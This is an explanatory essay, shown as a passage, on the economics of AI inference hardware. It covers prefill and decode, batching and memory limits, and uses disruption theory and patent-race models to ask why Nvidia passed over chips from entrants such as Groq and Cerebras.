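# Why established chipmakers pass over unconventional AI hardware, and whether new entrants displace them

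## Running AI models, and the chips that do it

A firm that leads a technology market regularly sees others try unconventional designs, and it usually chooses not to pursue them. Occasionally one of those designs takes a large part of the market. Economists and management scholars have never agreed on how to explain the leading firm's decision to pass it over. The firm may have made a mistake, a calculation about its own profits, or a sound judgement that turned out badly.

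The same question now applies to the chips that run AI models. The established firm is Nvidia, which became known for its video game graphics processors and took in $194 billion from data centres in its fiscal year 2026, according to Nvidia's annual report (2026). The entrants include Groq, Cerebras, Etched and d-Matrix, start-ups whose processors differ from Nvidia's in where they keep data or in how many kinds of work they can do. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are hyperscalers (very large cloud companies), buy Nvidia's chips and also design their own, so Nvidia counts them among both its customers and its competitors. Nvidia eventually took up some of the entrants' ideas. It licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and announced in August 2026 that a product built on it was in full production.

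### Prefill and decode

Training fits a model to data, and inference runs the trained model to produce answers. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload.

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed during inference, when the model is run. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far.

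The chip answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all of the prompt's tokens at once. It can use each weight it fetches on every token, a thousand times for a thousand-token prompt, so the speed of the arithmetic usually limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip cannot work ahead because each token depends on the one before. For a single user, it fetches the weights and uses each of them only once per token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as similar to training and decode as a different kind of job, in which the arithmetic units wait for memory. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a model named Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times more data per arithmetic operation in decode than in prefill.

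A key-value cache, or KV cache, connects the stages. It stores intermediate results for each token so far, so the chip does not have to process the earlier text again for every new token. The cache grows with the conversation, and in an ordinary model the chip rereads all of it at each decode step.

As a rule of thumb, arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode. *SPAD* (2025) shows, on a modelled Nvidia H100, that memory also starts to limit prefill when prompts are very short. Decode is increasingly limited by arithmetic when a chip serves many users together. But hardware trends have made the memory problem worse. Ma and Patterson, both of Google, note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (measured on 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose 17-fold.

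### A worked example

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, occupies 70 GB. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists Nvidia's B200 GPU as having 180 GB of usable memory, which it reads at 8 TB a second, and as doing 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The model therefore fits on one GPU, which can read all of it in 8.75 milliseconds. Since every token requires a full reading, one user can receive at most about 114 tokens a second.

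The arithmetic takes much less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 140 billion operations, which the B200 could finish in about 31 microseconds. The arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 8.75 milliseconds, so a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would serve this user no faster.

The remedy is batching. If 100 users are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it 100 times. The reading still takes 8.75 milliseconds and each user still gets 114 tokens a second, but the GPU now turns out 11,400. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the relation as

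$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes, B the memory bandwidth, C the operations per second and b the number of users in the batch. The first term is the time to read the weights, and b does not appear in it. The second term is the arithmetic, which grows with every user added. The two are equal when b = pC/2B, which for this GPU is about 281 users. Up to that point extra users cost nobody any speed. Past it, everyone's answer slows down and the cost per token stops falling.

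Serving many users at once greatly reduces the cost per token. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, roughly what SemiAnalysis estimates for a B200, a GPU serving one user would produce tokens at about $5 a million. With 281 users, the cost would fall to less than two cents a million. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope* (2026), a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX, Pope says that serving without batching can be a thousand times worse economically. He compares batches to trains that leave a station about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not they are full. A fuller batch lowers the cost per user but doesn't give anyone a faster response.

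These figures overstate the benefit of batching because they leave out the KV cache. Users share the weights, but each user's conversation needs its own cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that for a typical 70-billion-parameter model the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of text and 42.9 GB at 128,000. After loading the weights, the B200 has 110 GB left, enough for about 80 users with short conversations or two with very long ones. The chip must also read every user's cache, along with the weights, at each step. With 80 users, a step therefore takes about 22 milliseconds, and each user's speed falls to around 45 tokens a second. Total output is still about thirty times what a single user would get.

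Whoever runs the GPU therefore has to choose between many cheap tokens and fewer fast ones. Some AI coding services sell customers this choice, and Patel mentions fast modes that cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. At Hot Chips 2026, a chip-design conference, Nvidia showed performance curves for its newer Rubin GPUs. ServeTheHome reported that overall performance on these curves drops sharply when the operator raises the speed for each user. Several of the entrants are targeting high speed per user.

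There are ways round the cap of 114 without leaving GPUs:

- An operator can store each weight in half a byte, which halves the reading and doubles the cap, sometimes at a small loss of quality.
- Several GPUs can each hold a slice of the model and read their slices at the same time. The gain runs out because the GPUs must keep exchanging results. In a simplified calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, Erdil finds a best speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 of Nvidia's older H100s, about ten times what the memory bandwidth of one H100 would allow.
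- In speculative decoding a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so that one reading of the weights can yield several tokens.
- A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion at a time. This helps a lone user most. In a large batch different users need different parts of the model, the chip ends up reading nearly all of it, and Pope puts the efficient batch for such a model at around 2,000 conversations.

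Erdil concludes from the second of these methods, contrary to the usual account, that once an operator spreads a model over many GPUs, the delay in passing messages between them matters more than memory bandwidth. A chip with faster memory does not necessarily remove that delay, and if it holds less data, the operator needs more chips, which must pass more messages.

### What a GPU is, and what its generality buys

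A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable processor with many small cores (tens of thousands in Nvidia's current products) that work in parallel. GPUs suit games, which need the same calculation on millions of pixels, and they turned out to suit neural networks too, because those need the same calculation on millions of weights.

The 8 TB a second in the example comes from high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks right beside the processor, with far more connections than ordinary memory has. A GPU of the B200's generation has eight such stacks. HBM is hard to make, and Ma and Patterson show that its price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027.

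SRAM is memory on the processor chip itself. It is much faster than HBM, and reading from it takes far less energy than fetching data from off the chip, but it takes up room that the processor could use for arithmetic, so chips have little of it. Nvidia lists 500 MB of SRAM, read at 150 TB a second, for the Groq-derived chip it now sells. That chip has about 19 times the B200's memory bandwidth but less than one three-hundredth of its memory capacity. The 70 GB model would need 140 such chips for its weights alone.

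CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2006 so that programmers could use graphics chips for other calculations, and much AI software now depends on it. In the *Business* section of its annual filing, Nvidia says that more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools, and that over half of its engineers work on software.

Nvidia benefits from generality because it can spread the cost of developing one underlying design across games, scientific computing, training and inference. Generality also protects buyers against change. A cloud company can move a GPU from training to inference as demand shifts, and can expect it to run next year's models, whatever their design. Model designs do change, and Patel and Singh trace a series of revisions to the way models store their KV caches, the latest of which shrinks the cache about tenfold compared with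 the original method. A larger change would be a move to diffusion models, which generate a whole passage at once and then refine it. Ma and Patterson note that this raises the demand for arithmetic but not for memory bandwidth. If language models went that way, a chip designed around the bottleneck in decode would be optimized for the wrong constraint.

Nvidia adds that improvements to CUDA keep making old GPUs faster, which extends their useful life. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. Successive generations are compatible, so software improvements benefit GPUs that customers already own.

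Generality also makes GPUs less efficient. A GPU spends time and energy on fetching instructions and scheduling work that a more specialised chip could settle in advance, as the newsletter writer damnang2 points out in a survey of a dozen inference-chip companies. A chip that must be good at training also has a lot of arithmetic hardware that sits idle during decode. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU, or one of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), solely for language-model inference. Google has since split its eighth TPU generation into one chip for training and another for inference, according to Huxiu's *GPU帝国松动* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field.

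An unconventional chip here means an inference processor that sacrifices some of a GPU's generality, or does without its HBM, to gain speed or efficiency. Groq and Cerebras gave up memory capacity by relying on SRAM. d-Matrix adds cheaper, slower memory to a small amount of SRAM. Etched keeps HBM but set out to run only transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, although by June 2026 it said customers were testing other kinds of models as well. How unconventional a chip is remains a matter of degree. Google's TPUs are less general than GPUs, but they use HBM, and for years one line of chips did both training and inference.

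### Four accounts of the same decision

Four theories may explain why a firm in Nvidia's position would leave such chips to others. The first, disruption theory, developed by the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen, is that leading firms listen to their best customers, who have no use for an unconventional design at first but want it once it improves. The second is that a new product that would take sales from the firm's existing products is worth less to the firm than to an entrant, unless adopting it would keep a rival out. The third is that a firm whose teams and habits have developed around one arrangement of parts may misread a new arrangement even when it understands every part. The fourth is that most unconventional designs deserve to be passed over, so it is sensible for a firm to wait and then buy or copy the few that work.

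Arguments about particular cases often run together whether the established firm ignored the design, whether the design was better, and who took the sales. A firm can study a design closely and still decline it, and a better chip can lose. Kept apart, these points lead to the facts on which the four accounts differ:

- Did the firm understand the design and turn it down, or did it misjudge what the design could do? Disruption theory and the profit account both allow for a well-informed refusal. The organisational account expects a misreading, or a botched attempt.
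- Did the firm's most important customers want the product at the time? If they were already asking for it, disruption theory has little to explain.
- Would the new product have replaced the firm's own sales, or sales that a rival was about to take anyway?
- When the firm did commit money and people, did it succeed? Failure after a serious effort is hard to put down to weak incentives.
- How many designs that looked just as promising did leading firms pass over, only for them to come to nothing? The fourth account depends on this number, and histories of famous failures rarely supply it.
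- For which work was the design better, at what cost, and for how long?
- Did the sales go to start-ups, to large customers building for themselves, or back to the established firm?

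## Disruption: leading firms follow their best customers

Disruption theory explains how a well-run firm can lose its market through decisions that were sensible at the time. Christensen developed it in the 1990s from a history of disk drive manufacturers. *Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995) presented it to managers with examples of leading companies. Goodyear and Firestone were late to radial tyres, Xerox left small copiers to Canon, and IBM was years late to minicomputers. A lack of engineering skill is unlikely to explain IBM's delay, because minicomputers were much simpler than the mainframes it was already building.

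Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, attributes the failure of leading firms to good management. They kept listening to their customers and investing heavily in what those customers would want next, as they had done when they were succeeding.

### How a project loses its funding

Bower and Christensen argue that customers have great power over a company's investments because they supply the money it depends on. Before managers fund a product, they ask whether customers want it, how big the market will be and whether it will make a profit. A faster version of what the best customers already buy does better on these questions than a product for a market that barely exists, because nobody can name the new market's buyers or estimate how many there will be.

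Middle managers do much of a firm's choosing between projects, because they decide which ideas to champion. *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) found that projects for powerful customers gained funding and momentum, while projects without customers stalled. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a history of the theory, reports that this happened even when senior managers had explicitly set out to enter the new markets. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Disruption*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, Christensen counts weeding out projects that would lower profits among the main achievements of a well-managed company.

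A leading firm's size makes the problem worse. A new market worth $100 million a year could support a good start-up, but it equals only about 0.05% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026.

Whether a leading firm develops a new technology depends much less on how novel it is than on whether the firm's existing customers can use it. Christensen and Bower found that established disk drive makers led the industry in new technologies of every sort, even radical ones, as long as existing customers had a use for them. The same firms failed to develop simpler products that were useful only in emerging markets.

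In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen describes firms as making these decisions within a value network, a chain of suppliers and customers whose products end up in one system of use. In his account, the members of a network share a ranking of what matters in a product, and serving them requires a particular cost structure. Mainframe makers, for instance, had no interest in smaller disk drives, while laptop makers put small size first. A firm that has grown up in one network has costs suited to that network. If it supports a large sales force and several laboratories, it needs a high margin on each sale, so a low-margin product seems a poor use of good engineers. The same product can be an excellent business for an entrant with few costs and no other customers.

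Firms therefore move up into more profitable markets quite easily but find it very hard to move down, a pattern Christensen discusses in the chapter *What Goes Up, Can't Go Down*. Entrants follow the same pattern. Several usually share the new market at first, and the established firm's prices are high enough that they can charge less and still make money. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) call this a price umbrella in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*. When the established firm leaves the market, the entrants lose this protection and undercut one another. Those that can improve their products move into the market above, where they compete against a firm with higher costs. The established firm can retreat again to its most demanding customers, and its margins may even improve for a while.

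### What counts as disruptive

People now use the word "disruption" well beyond the theory. Christensen and colleagues counted 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016 that used "disruptive innovation" or a similar term, compared with 133 in management journals. Many popular writers use the word for any upheaval in which a leading firm gets into trouble.

The definition of 2015 is much narrower. A disruptive product has to start in one of two kinds of market that established firms neglect:

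- **Low-end.** These customers already buy the established product, but it does more than they need, and the entrant offers them something good enough for less. Discount shops and steel minimills began this way.
- **New-market.** These customers were buying nothing. When Xerox was selling expensive copiers to large corporations, school librarians and bowling leagues made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other firms sold them personal copiers, and gradually built a major position in the market that Xerox cared about.

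In both cases, most of the established firm's customers consider the new product inferior at first and switch only once it is good enough for them. An innovation that improves on what existing customers value is a sustaining one, even if it is a major breakthrough. Christensen and colleagues classify Uber as a sustaining innovation because it started in San Francisco, which had plenty of taxis, and mostly served people who already hired rides.

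Whether an innovation is disruptive also depends on which firms it is supposed to disrupt. Apple's iPhone was a sustaining innovation in the smartphone market because it competed for the customers that other phone makers wanted. The same article treats it as disruptive to laptops, which it gradually replaced as many people's main way of getting online.

Established firms will probably respond weakly or late to a disruptive innovation, but they will fight a sustaining one and either outdo the entrant or buy it. Christensen found that only 6 percent of the disk drive entrants that took the sustaining route succeeded. A disruptive start doesn't guarantee success either, as the many failed internet retailers of the late 1990s showed.

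### When the lines cross

Christensen's best-known diagram has one line for the performance mainstream customers need and steeper lines for the performance products provide. A new product can start far below what those customers need and still reach it if the product improves faster than the need grows.

Suppose that the new product offers 25 percent of what mainstream customers need. It improves by 50 percent a year, and their needs grow by 10 percent. The time until it is good enough is

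$$t = \frac{\ln(N/P)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+d}\right)} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(1.5/1.1)} \approx 4.5\ \text{years}$$

where N is the need today, P the new product's performance today, g its yearly rate of improvement and d the yearly growth of the need. The table sets today's need at 100 and assumes that the established product exactly meets it at the start and also improves by 50 percent a year.

| Year | Mainstream need | New product | Established product |
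|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 38 | 150 |
| 2 | 121 | 56 | 225 |
| 3 | 133 | 84 | 338 |
| 4 | 146 | 127 | 506 |
| 5 | 161 | 190 | 759 |

The established product remains four times as good as the entrant's throughout, but the entrant doesn't need to catch up, because by year 5 the established product provides nearly five times what mainstream customers need. Christensen calls this performance oversupply and argues in another chapter of the book, *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, that it creates the opening for a disruptive technology.

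The arithmetic also shows why the established firm tends to be late. If it needs two years to develop a rival product, then to be in time it has to start about two and a half years in, when the new product meets only 54 percent of the mainstream need and customers, if asked, will truthfully say they don't want it.

The result depends heavily on how fast needs grow. If they grow by 40 percent a year instead of 10, the product takes 20 years to meet them, and if they grow by 50 percent, it never does. The starting gap matters less, since a product that begins at 50 percent of the need gets there only about two years sooner. In the real cases that Christensen and colleagues cite, the minimill company Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steelmakers, and the personal computer maker Compaq took 12 to catch up with DEC, the leader in minicomputers.

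### Why a customer would take the worse product

Once the entrant's product is good enough for mainstream customers, they still need a reason to prefer it to a better one. Ron Adner, a strategy scholar, addressed this in 2002 with a mathematical model of demand. Christensen and colleagues credit Adner's work with explaining why entrants invade and established firms retreat, which the disk drive interviews had not done.

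In the model, customers need a minimum level of performance and value each further increase less. A customer in year 5 of the table might get $1,000 of value from a product that meets the need of 161 units, plus 50 cents for each unit above that. The established product provides 759 units for $900, so its value to the customer exceeds its price by $399. The new product provides 190 units for $400, and its value exceeds its price by $614. The customer therefore buys the new product, even though it costs $2.11 per unit of performance and the established one costs $1.19. If each extra unit were worth more than about 88 cents, the customer would stay with the established product.

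The other condition for disruption is that the entrant's improvements win over mainstream customers while the established firm's improvements do little for customers in the niche. The entrant can then compete for the mainstream without having to defend its own market. If mainstream customers have no use for the qualities that matter in the niche, the two technologies remain in separate markets however good they become. If each group would use the other's product, each firm can enter the other's market and the result is ordinary competition.

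*Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (Adner and Zemsky, 2005) shows that the threat of disruption also depends on how many firms use each technology, how large the markets are and whether firms can charge different customers different prices. An entrant that must charge everyone the same price has to give up profit in its niche to win mainstream customers. If the niche is lucrative, the entrant may prefer to stay there. If it has many rivals in the niche, prices there will already be low, so it has less to lose by expanding.

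### Fast chips

Fast inference does not fit the strict definition of disruption well. Customers who want speed tend to be demanding, such as the AI coding services that sell fast modes at six times the normal price. A leading AI company that buys special hardware for such a service is the kind of customer Nvidia already tries to please, so selling it a chip at a premium is a sustaining innovation, even if the chip's design is unconventional.

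*Case Article—Seagate–Quantum*, a teaching case about disk drives, uses the term high-end encroachment for when a new product sells first to high-end customers, as Intel's Pentium 4 processor did. In low-end encroachment, the disruptive pattern, the new product starts at the bottom of the market and moves up.

The Groq-derived chip could also be classified as disruptive. It has very little memory capacity but is strong on speed, which many buyers used to care less about, and disruptive products often have a similar mix of weaknesses and strengths. Fast inference may also create a new market by making possible some uses that nobody was paying for before. But disruptive entrants usually win neglected customers by being cheaper or simpler, and the fast service is no simpler and costs six times the normal price.

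Christensen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Tesla, which started with people willing to spend $70,000 or more on a car. Established carmakers wanted those buyers too, so the predicted outcome was either a takeover by a much larger firm or a long fight, and "a long fight" could describe most of what could have happened. Applied to fast inference, this reasoning implies that Nvidia would respond vigorously, which is consistent with its licensing of Groq's technology. The theory may still explain why Nvidia didn't act sooner. As long as its best customers were buying GPUs mainly for training, few powerful customers were pushing for a chip designed for fast decode.

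Christensen and colleagues also describe "cramming", the habit among established firms of forcing a potentially disruptive technology into their existing markets. In the 1950s RCA used transistors in the markets it already served with vacuum tubes, while Sony put them in cheap radios for teenagers and later used them to compete with RCA in televisions. Nvidia's sale of a Groq-derived chip to data centres might be cramming, but only if the design could have taken a disruptive path instead.

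### Cheap chips

A better candidate would be a cheap, inflexible chip for a neglected use, such as a processor for toys or factory sensors that costs a few dollars and runs only one small language model. Toy makers would not use a B200, so their alternative to the chip would be no AI at all, and its inflexibility would hardly matter. Nvidia's main customers would have no use for the chip, and the profit on each one would be tiny by Nvidia's standards. To disrupt Nvidia, the maker would then have to improve the chip until it could do ordinary data centre work.

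That second step is doubtful for two reasons. First, customers' needs may grow too fast for the chip to catch up. If customers keep moving to larger models and longer conversations, the performance they need will keep rising steeply.

The other is that data centres buy processors by the thousand. The customer in Adner's model buys one product and can save money by accepting a weaker one. A data centre operator that accepts a weaker chip needs more of them, along with the power and networking to run them. The operator cares about the cost per token, so a low price per chip helps only if that cost is also low.

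Oversupply is clearest in the speed of chatbots. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about five tokens a second, while the B200 in the earlier example generated around 45 a second for each of its 80 users. Such readers might accept slower answers for less money, but GPUs can serve them too, because the operator can put more users in each batch and charge less for the slower tokens. An entrant would have to beat the GPU at its most economical setting, which is much harder than beating it at its fast, expensive one.

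*How a 30-Year-Old Chart Explains Intel's Fall, Nvidia's Rise, and DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025), an IMD essay by a former doctoral student of Christensen's, applies the theory to Nvidia differently. It compares Nvidia with Intel, which stuck with powerful, profitable processors while energy-efficient chips based on designs from the British company ARM took over smartphones. The low-end disrupter in the essay is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that reportedly trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, compared with estimates starting at $63 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

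The comparison is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek entered the market for AI models, where the established firms were companies like OpenAI. In the chip market it was a customer, and it trained the model on Nvidia GPUs made to comply with American export restrictions. Efficient models could hurt Nvidia by reducing the number of GPUs that each task needs, but they could also increase demand for GPUs by making AI cheap enough for many more people to use. Nvidia earned its $194 billion from data centres in the fiscal year after DeepSeek's breakthrough, though one good year can't show whether entrants will eventually displace it, since that process may take decades.

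### Feldman and Rao

Some of the strongest claims come from executives whose companies sell competing chips. *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, responded to the deal by announcing the end of Nvidia's moat. He argued that the belief that GPUs were all anyone needed for AI had protected Nvidia from start-ups, and that Nvidia itself had now undermined that belief. In his view, inference is splitting into separate markets, including one where speed is "the entire value proposition" and only a different architecture can deliver it.

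Feldman had a stake in this, because Cerebras sells such an architecture and had filed to go public. An analyst also told Goldman that Cerebras was a possible acquisition target. The deal is reasonable evidence that Nvidia no longer considered GPUs sufficient for every kind of inference. But Nvidia could now offer customers the alternative itself, so the deal is weak evidence that it would lose the sales. And if important customers will pay more for speed, Feldman has described a sustaining innovation, the kind that established firms usually defend against successfully.

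Naveen Rao, who previously founded the AI company MosaicML, argues that Groq, d-Matrix and Cerebras are not disruptive because they are still optimising the kind of digital computer that engineers have been building for 80 years. Rao says this made sense when no single workload took up more than 2 percent of all computing, but expects AI to take up 95 percent within a few years, which would justify a completely different machine. Rao's start-up, Unconventional AI, is trying to build one that computes with the physical behaviour of silicon, and to redesign neural networks to match. It had just raised $475 million, so Rao too had a reason to portray the existing start-ups as conventional.

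Rao's conclusion matches the strict definition, but for a different reason. Rao considers how radical the technology is, whereas Christensen asked who buys it first and whether the established firm wants those buyers. The disruptive products in *The Innovator's Dilemma* were generally straightforward, combining off-the-shelf components in a simpler arrangement. If Unconventional AI's machine works and its first customers are hyperscalers looking for cheaper inference, it too will be a sustaining innovation, and Nvidia will have a strong reason to respond. Rao says the work could take five years or more.

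## Profit incentives: protecting old sales against keeping rivals out

In disruption theory, a leading firm turns down a new product because its best customers have no use for it yet. Economists have another explanation, which applies even when those customers want the product and the firm's managers understand it perfectly. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm would earn with an innovation and without it. An established firm already has profits to lose, so its incentive can differ from an entrant's.

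Kenneth Arrow found in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery found that a monopolist will outbid an entrant for the same invention. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum showed that the entrant may put more effort into inventing than the monopolist. These results differ because they rest on different assumptions, and one numerical example can show how.

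### Arrow's secure monopolist

Suppose a monopolist makes chips for 60 each and can sell Q of them at a price of 100 − Q. Its highest possible profit is 400, from selling 20 chips at 80 each. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 50, the highest possible profit rises by 225 to 625, from selling 25 chips at 75 each.

Now suppose that many firms make the same chip at a cost of 60. Competition holds the price at 60, and buyers take 40 chips. An inventor who patents the cheaper method can charge these firms a royalty of 10 a chip, but no more, because they could always go back to the old method. The royalties come to 400. (The monopolist's old profit was also 400, but that is a coincidence.)

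Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved that the monopolist has the weaker incentive to invent, whatever the size of the cost reduction. The economist Jean Tirole later named the reason the replacement effect. Of the monopolist's 625, 400 replaces profit it was already earning, whereas the inventor had no earlier profit to lose. Managers usually call this cannibalisation.

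An inventor who controlled the cheaper method would like to charge 75 for the chip, but can't because other firms can make it for 60. An innovation is drastic if the monopoly price under the new method is below the old unit cost, so that firms using the old method can't compete even at zero profit. In this example, the innovation is drastic if the new cost is below 20. At a cost of 10, the monopoly price is 55 and the profit is 2,025. The inventor could collect all of that profit in royalties, while the existing monopolist would gain only 1,625.

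The gap of 400 in the drastic case equals the monopolist's entire old profit, and Arrow shows that the gap can never exceed that profit. But the replacement effect is strongest for small improvements when measured relative to the value of the invention. A tiny cost reduction is worth almost twice as much to the inventor as to the monopolist, while the drastic one is worth only 1.25 times as much.

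Arrow's model makes the unusual assumption that only the monopolist can invent for its market. Arrow wrote that a temporary monopoly, where new firms can still enter with their own innovations, should be considered closer to competition. Nvidia is in this position, since start-ups and hyperscalers can and do design rival chips. The replacement effect still applies to Nvidia, but the company also has an incentive to keep rivals out.

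### Bidding against an entrant

Gilbert and Newbery treated the race for a patent as an auction in which an entrant can bid and the firm willing to spend the most on research wins.

If the entrant wins the auction in the example, it can charge just under 60, sell 40 chips and earn 400. The monopolist, whose costs are still 60, sells nothing. If the monopolist wins, it earns 625. The entrant would therefore pay up to 400 for the patent and the monopolist up to 625, so the monopolist wins by paying slightly more than 400.

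The monopolist's 625 consists of the 225 it would gain from the invention even without a rival and the 400 of old profit it would lose if a rival got the invention. The old profit, which weakened its incentive to innovate in Arrow's case, strengthens that incentive here. Buying or developing an innovation to keep a rival from having it is called pre-emption. It is profitable because one firm that controls a market can earn more than two competing firms combined, which Tirole named the efficiency effect.

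The monopolist would also outbid the entrant if the two firms competed by choosing quantities instead of undercutting each other's prices. An entrant with the patent would still earn 400, and the former monopolist would keep 100. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 525 for the patent, more than the entrant could afford. It might even buy a technology it doesn't intend to use. If the new method also cost 60 a chip, an entrant with the patent would earn about 178, and so would the established firm. The monopolist would pay up to 222 to prevent this.

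Pre-emption becomes much less attractive when there are several ways into the market. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, notes that an entrant needs only one patent to get in, so the established firm must win them all to keep it out. With two such methods available, each costing 60 a chip, the monopolist would have to outbid the entrant twice, at about 178 each time. It would spend 356 to protect an advantage worth 222, so it would do better to let the entrant in. New ways in may also keep appearing, and as Vickers puts it, "a preemptor's work is never done". The inference-chip market seems to be like this, since buying one start-up's design would not stop others from trying a different memory arrangement or a more specialised processor.

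Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the winner could not sell the patent afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that their result depends on this assumption. If the entrant won in the example, the patent would be worth 400 to the entrant and 625 to the monopolist, so both would profit from a sale at any price in between. A monopolist that is bad at research can therefore leave the work to a better inventor and buy the patent. Nvidia's licensing of Groq's technology, if it was pre-emption at all, resembles such a purchase more than the original auction.

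Gilbert and Newbery replied that a firm able to buy a rival's patent could usually buy the rival's research staff and equipment beforehand. Vickers thought that competition authorities would probably block a sale that restored a monopoly, and that the original argument therefore held in most cases. That judgement dates from 1985 and concerned exclusive patent licences, so it may not apply to deals that take another legal form.

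### When nobody can be sure of winning

Whoever spends the most is certain to get the invention in the auction, but not in chip development. The monopolist's calculation changes if the entrant may fail.

Let p be the chance that the entrant will get the invention if the monopolist does not. A monopolist that does nothing can expect to keep 400(1 − p) of its old profit, so the invention is worth

$$625 - 400(1-p) = 225 + 400p$$

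to it. With p = 0 this is Arrow's 225, and with p = 1 it is Gilbert and Newbery's 625. The invention is worth 400 to the entrant, so the monopolist values it more only if p is above about 44 percent. The table repeats the calculation for larger inventions.

| New unit cost (old cost 60) | Worth to a secure monopolist | Worth to an entrant | Worth to a monopolist certain to lose it otherwise | Chance of entrant's success above which the monopolist values it more |
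|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 625 | 44% |
| 30 | 825 | 1,200 | 1,225 | 94% |
| 10 (drastic) | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 | none |

Pre-empting an entrant is worth the most to a monopolist, relative to what the entrant would bid, when the invention is modest. If the invention is drastic, meaning that whoever wins it will have the market to itself, the monopolist can value it at most as highly as the entrant does, and values it less than the entrant does if the entrant might fail.

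Reinganum worked this out for a race in which each firm's spending raises its chance of success at every moment but never guarantees it. Let x and y be the success rates that the established firm and the challenger choose, c the yearly cost of research, r the interest rate, V the value of winning and π the established firm's current yearly profit. For a drastic innovation, the values of the two firms' positions, in the form that Vickers gives, are

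$$\text{established firm: } \frac{\pi + xV - c(x)}{x+y+r} \qquad\qquad \text{challenger: } \frac{yV - c(y)}{x+y+r}$$

Only the established firm earns π, the profit from old sales. A firm that succeeds gives up its present position for the prize, so each firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more equals V minus the value of that position. The established firm's position is worth more because it includes π, so it stops at a lower level of effort. Easing off slightly lowers its chance of winning but prolongs the time it can expect to collect π.

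The entrant's lead can be small. Suppose the profits in the drastic example are yearly, the interest rate is 10 percent and research costs rise with the square of effort. If neither firm expects to succeed for a very long time, the entrant invests about 25 percent more than the established firm and has about a 55 percent chance of succeeding first. If each firm has roughly a one in four chance of success every year, the entrant's chance of being first falls to about 51 percent. The lead shrinks because, once a rival looks likely to succeed soon, the established firm has little old profit left to protect by waiting.

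Reinganum's ranking also holds for some innovations that are not quite drastic. In the original example, where the cost falls to 50, the two firms would invest equally if each had about an 8 percent chance of success a year. The entrant invests more if success is less likely than that, and the monopolist invests more if it is likelier. Gilbert reports that it is not hard to construct plausible cases of non-drastic innovation in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

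Gilbert and Newbery objected that Reinganum had changed the order of moves as well as adding uncertainty. Their auction gives the same result as a race in which the monopolist commits itself first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Vickers concluded that both differences matter and that neither order of moves is convincing, because real firms adjust their research as a race goes on. In some later models that allow for this, a firm with a large enough lead can make its rivals give up, if experience matters and success is fairly predictable. In others, the leader relies on what it already knows and a follower catches up by spending more.

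Reinganum, in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, extended the analysis to a series of inventions, where each leader holds a monopoly until a challenger displaces it. Gilbert notes that every invention in this model is drastic. The model would therefore be a poor guide to a market where the old product remains a serious competitor to the new one.

### A dominant seller of GPUs

These models concern patents, usually on cheaper ways to make the same product. Applying them to Nvidia requires knowing how a cheaper inference chip would affect GPU sales, how soon a rival could supply one, and whether Nvidia is short of anything it needs to make both products.

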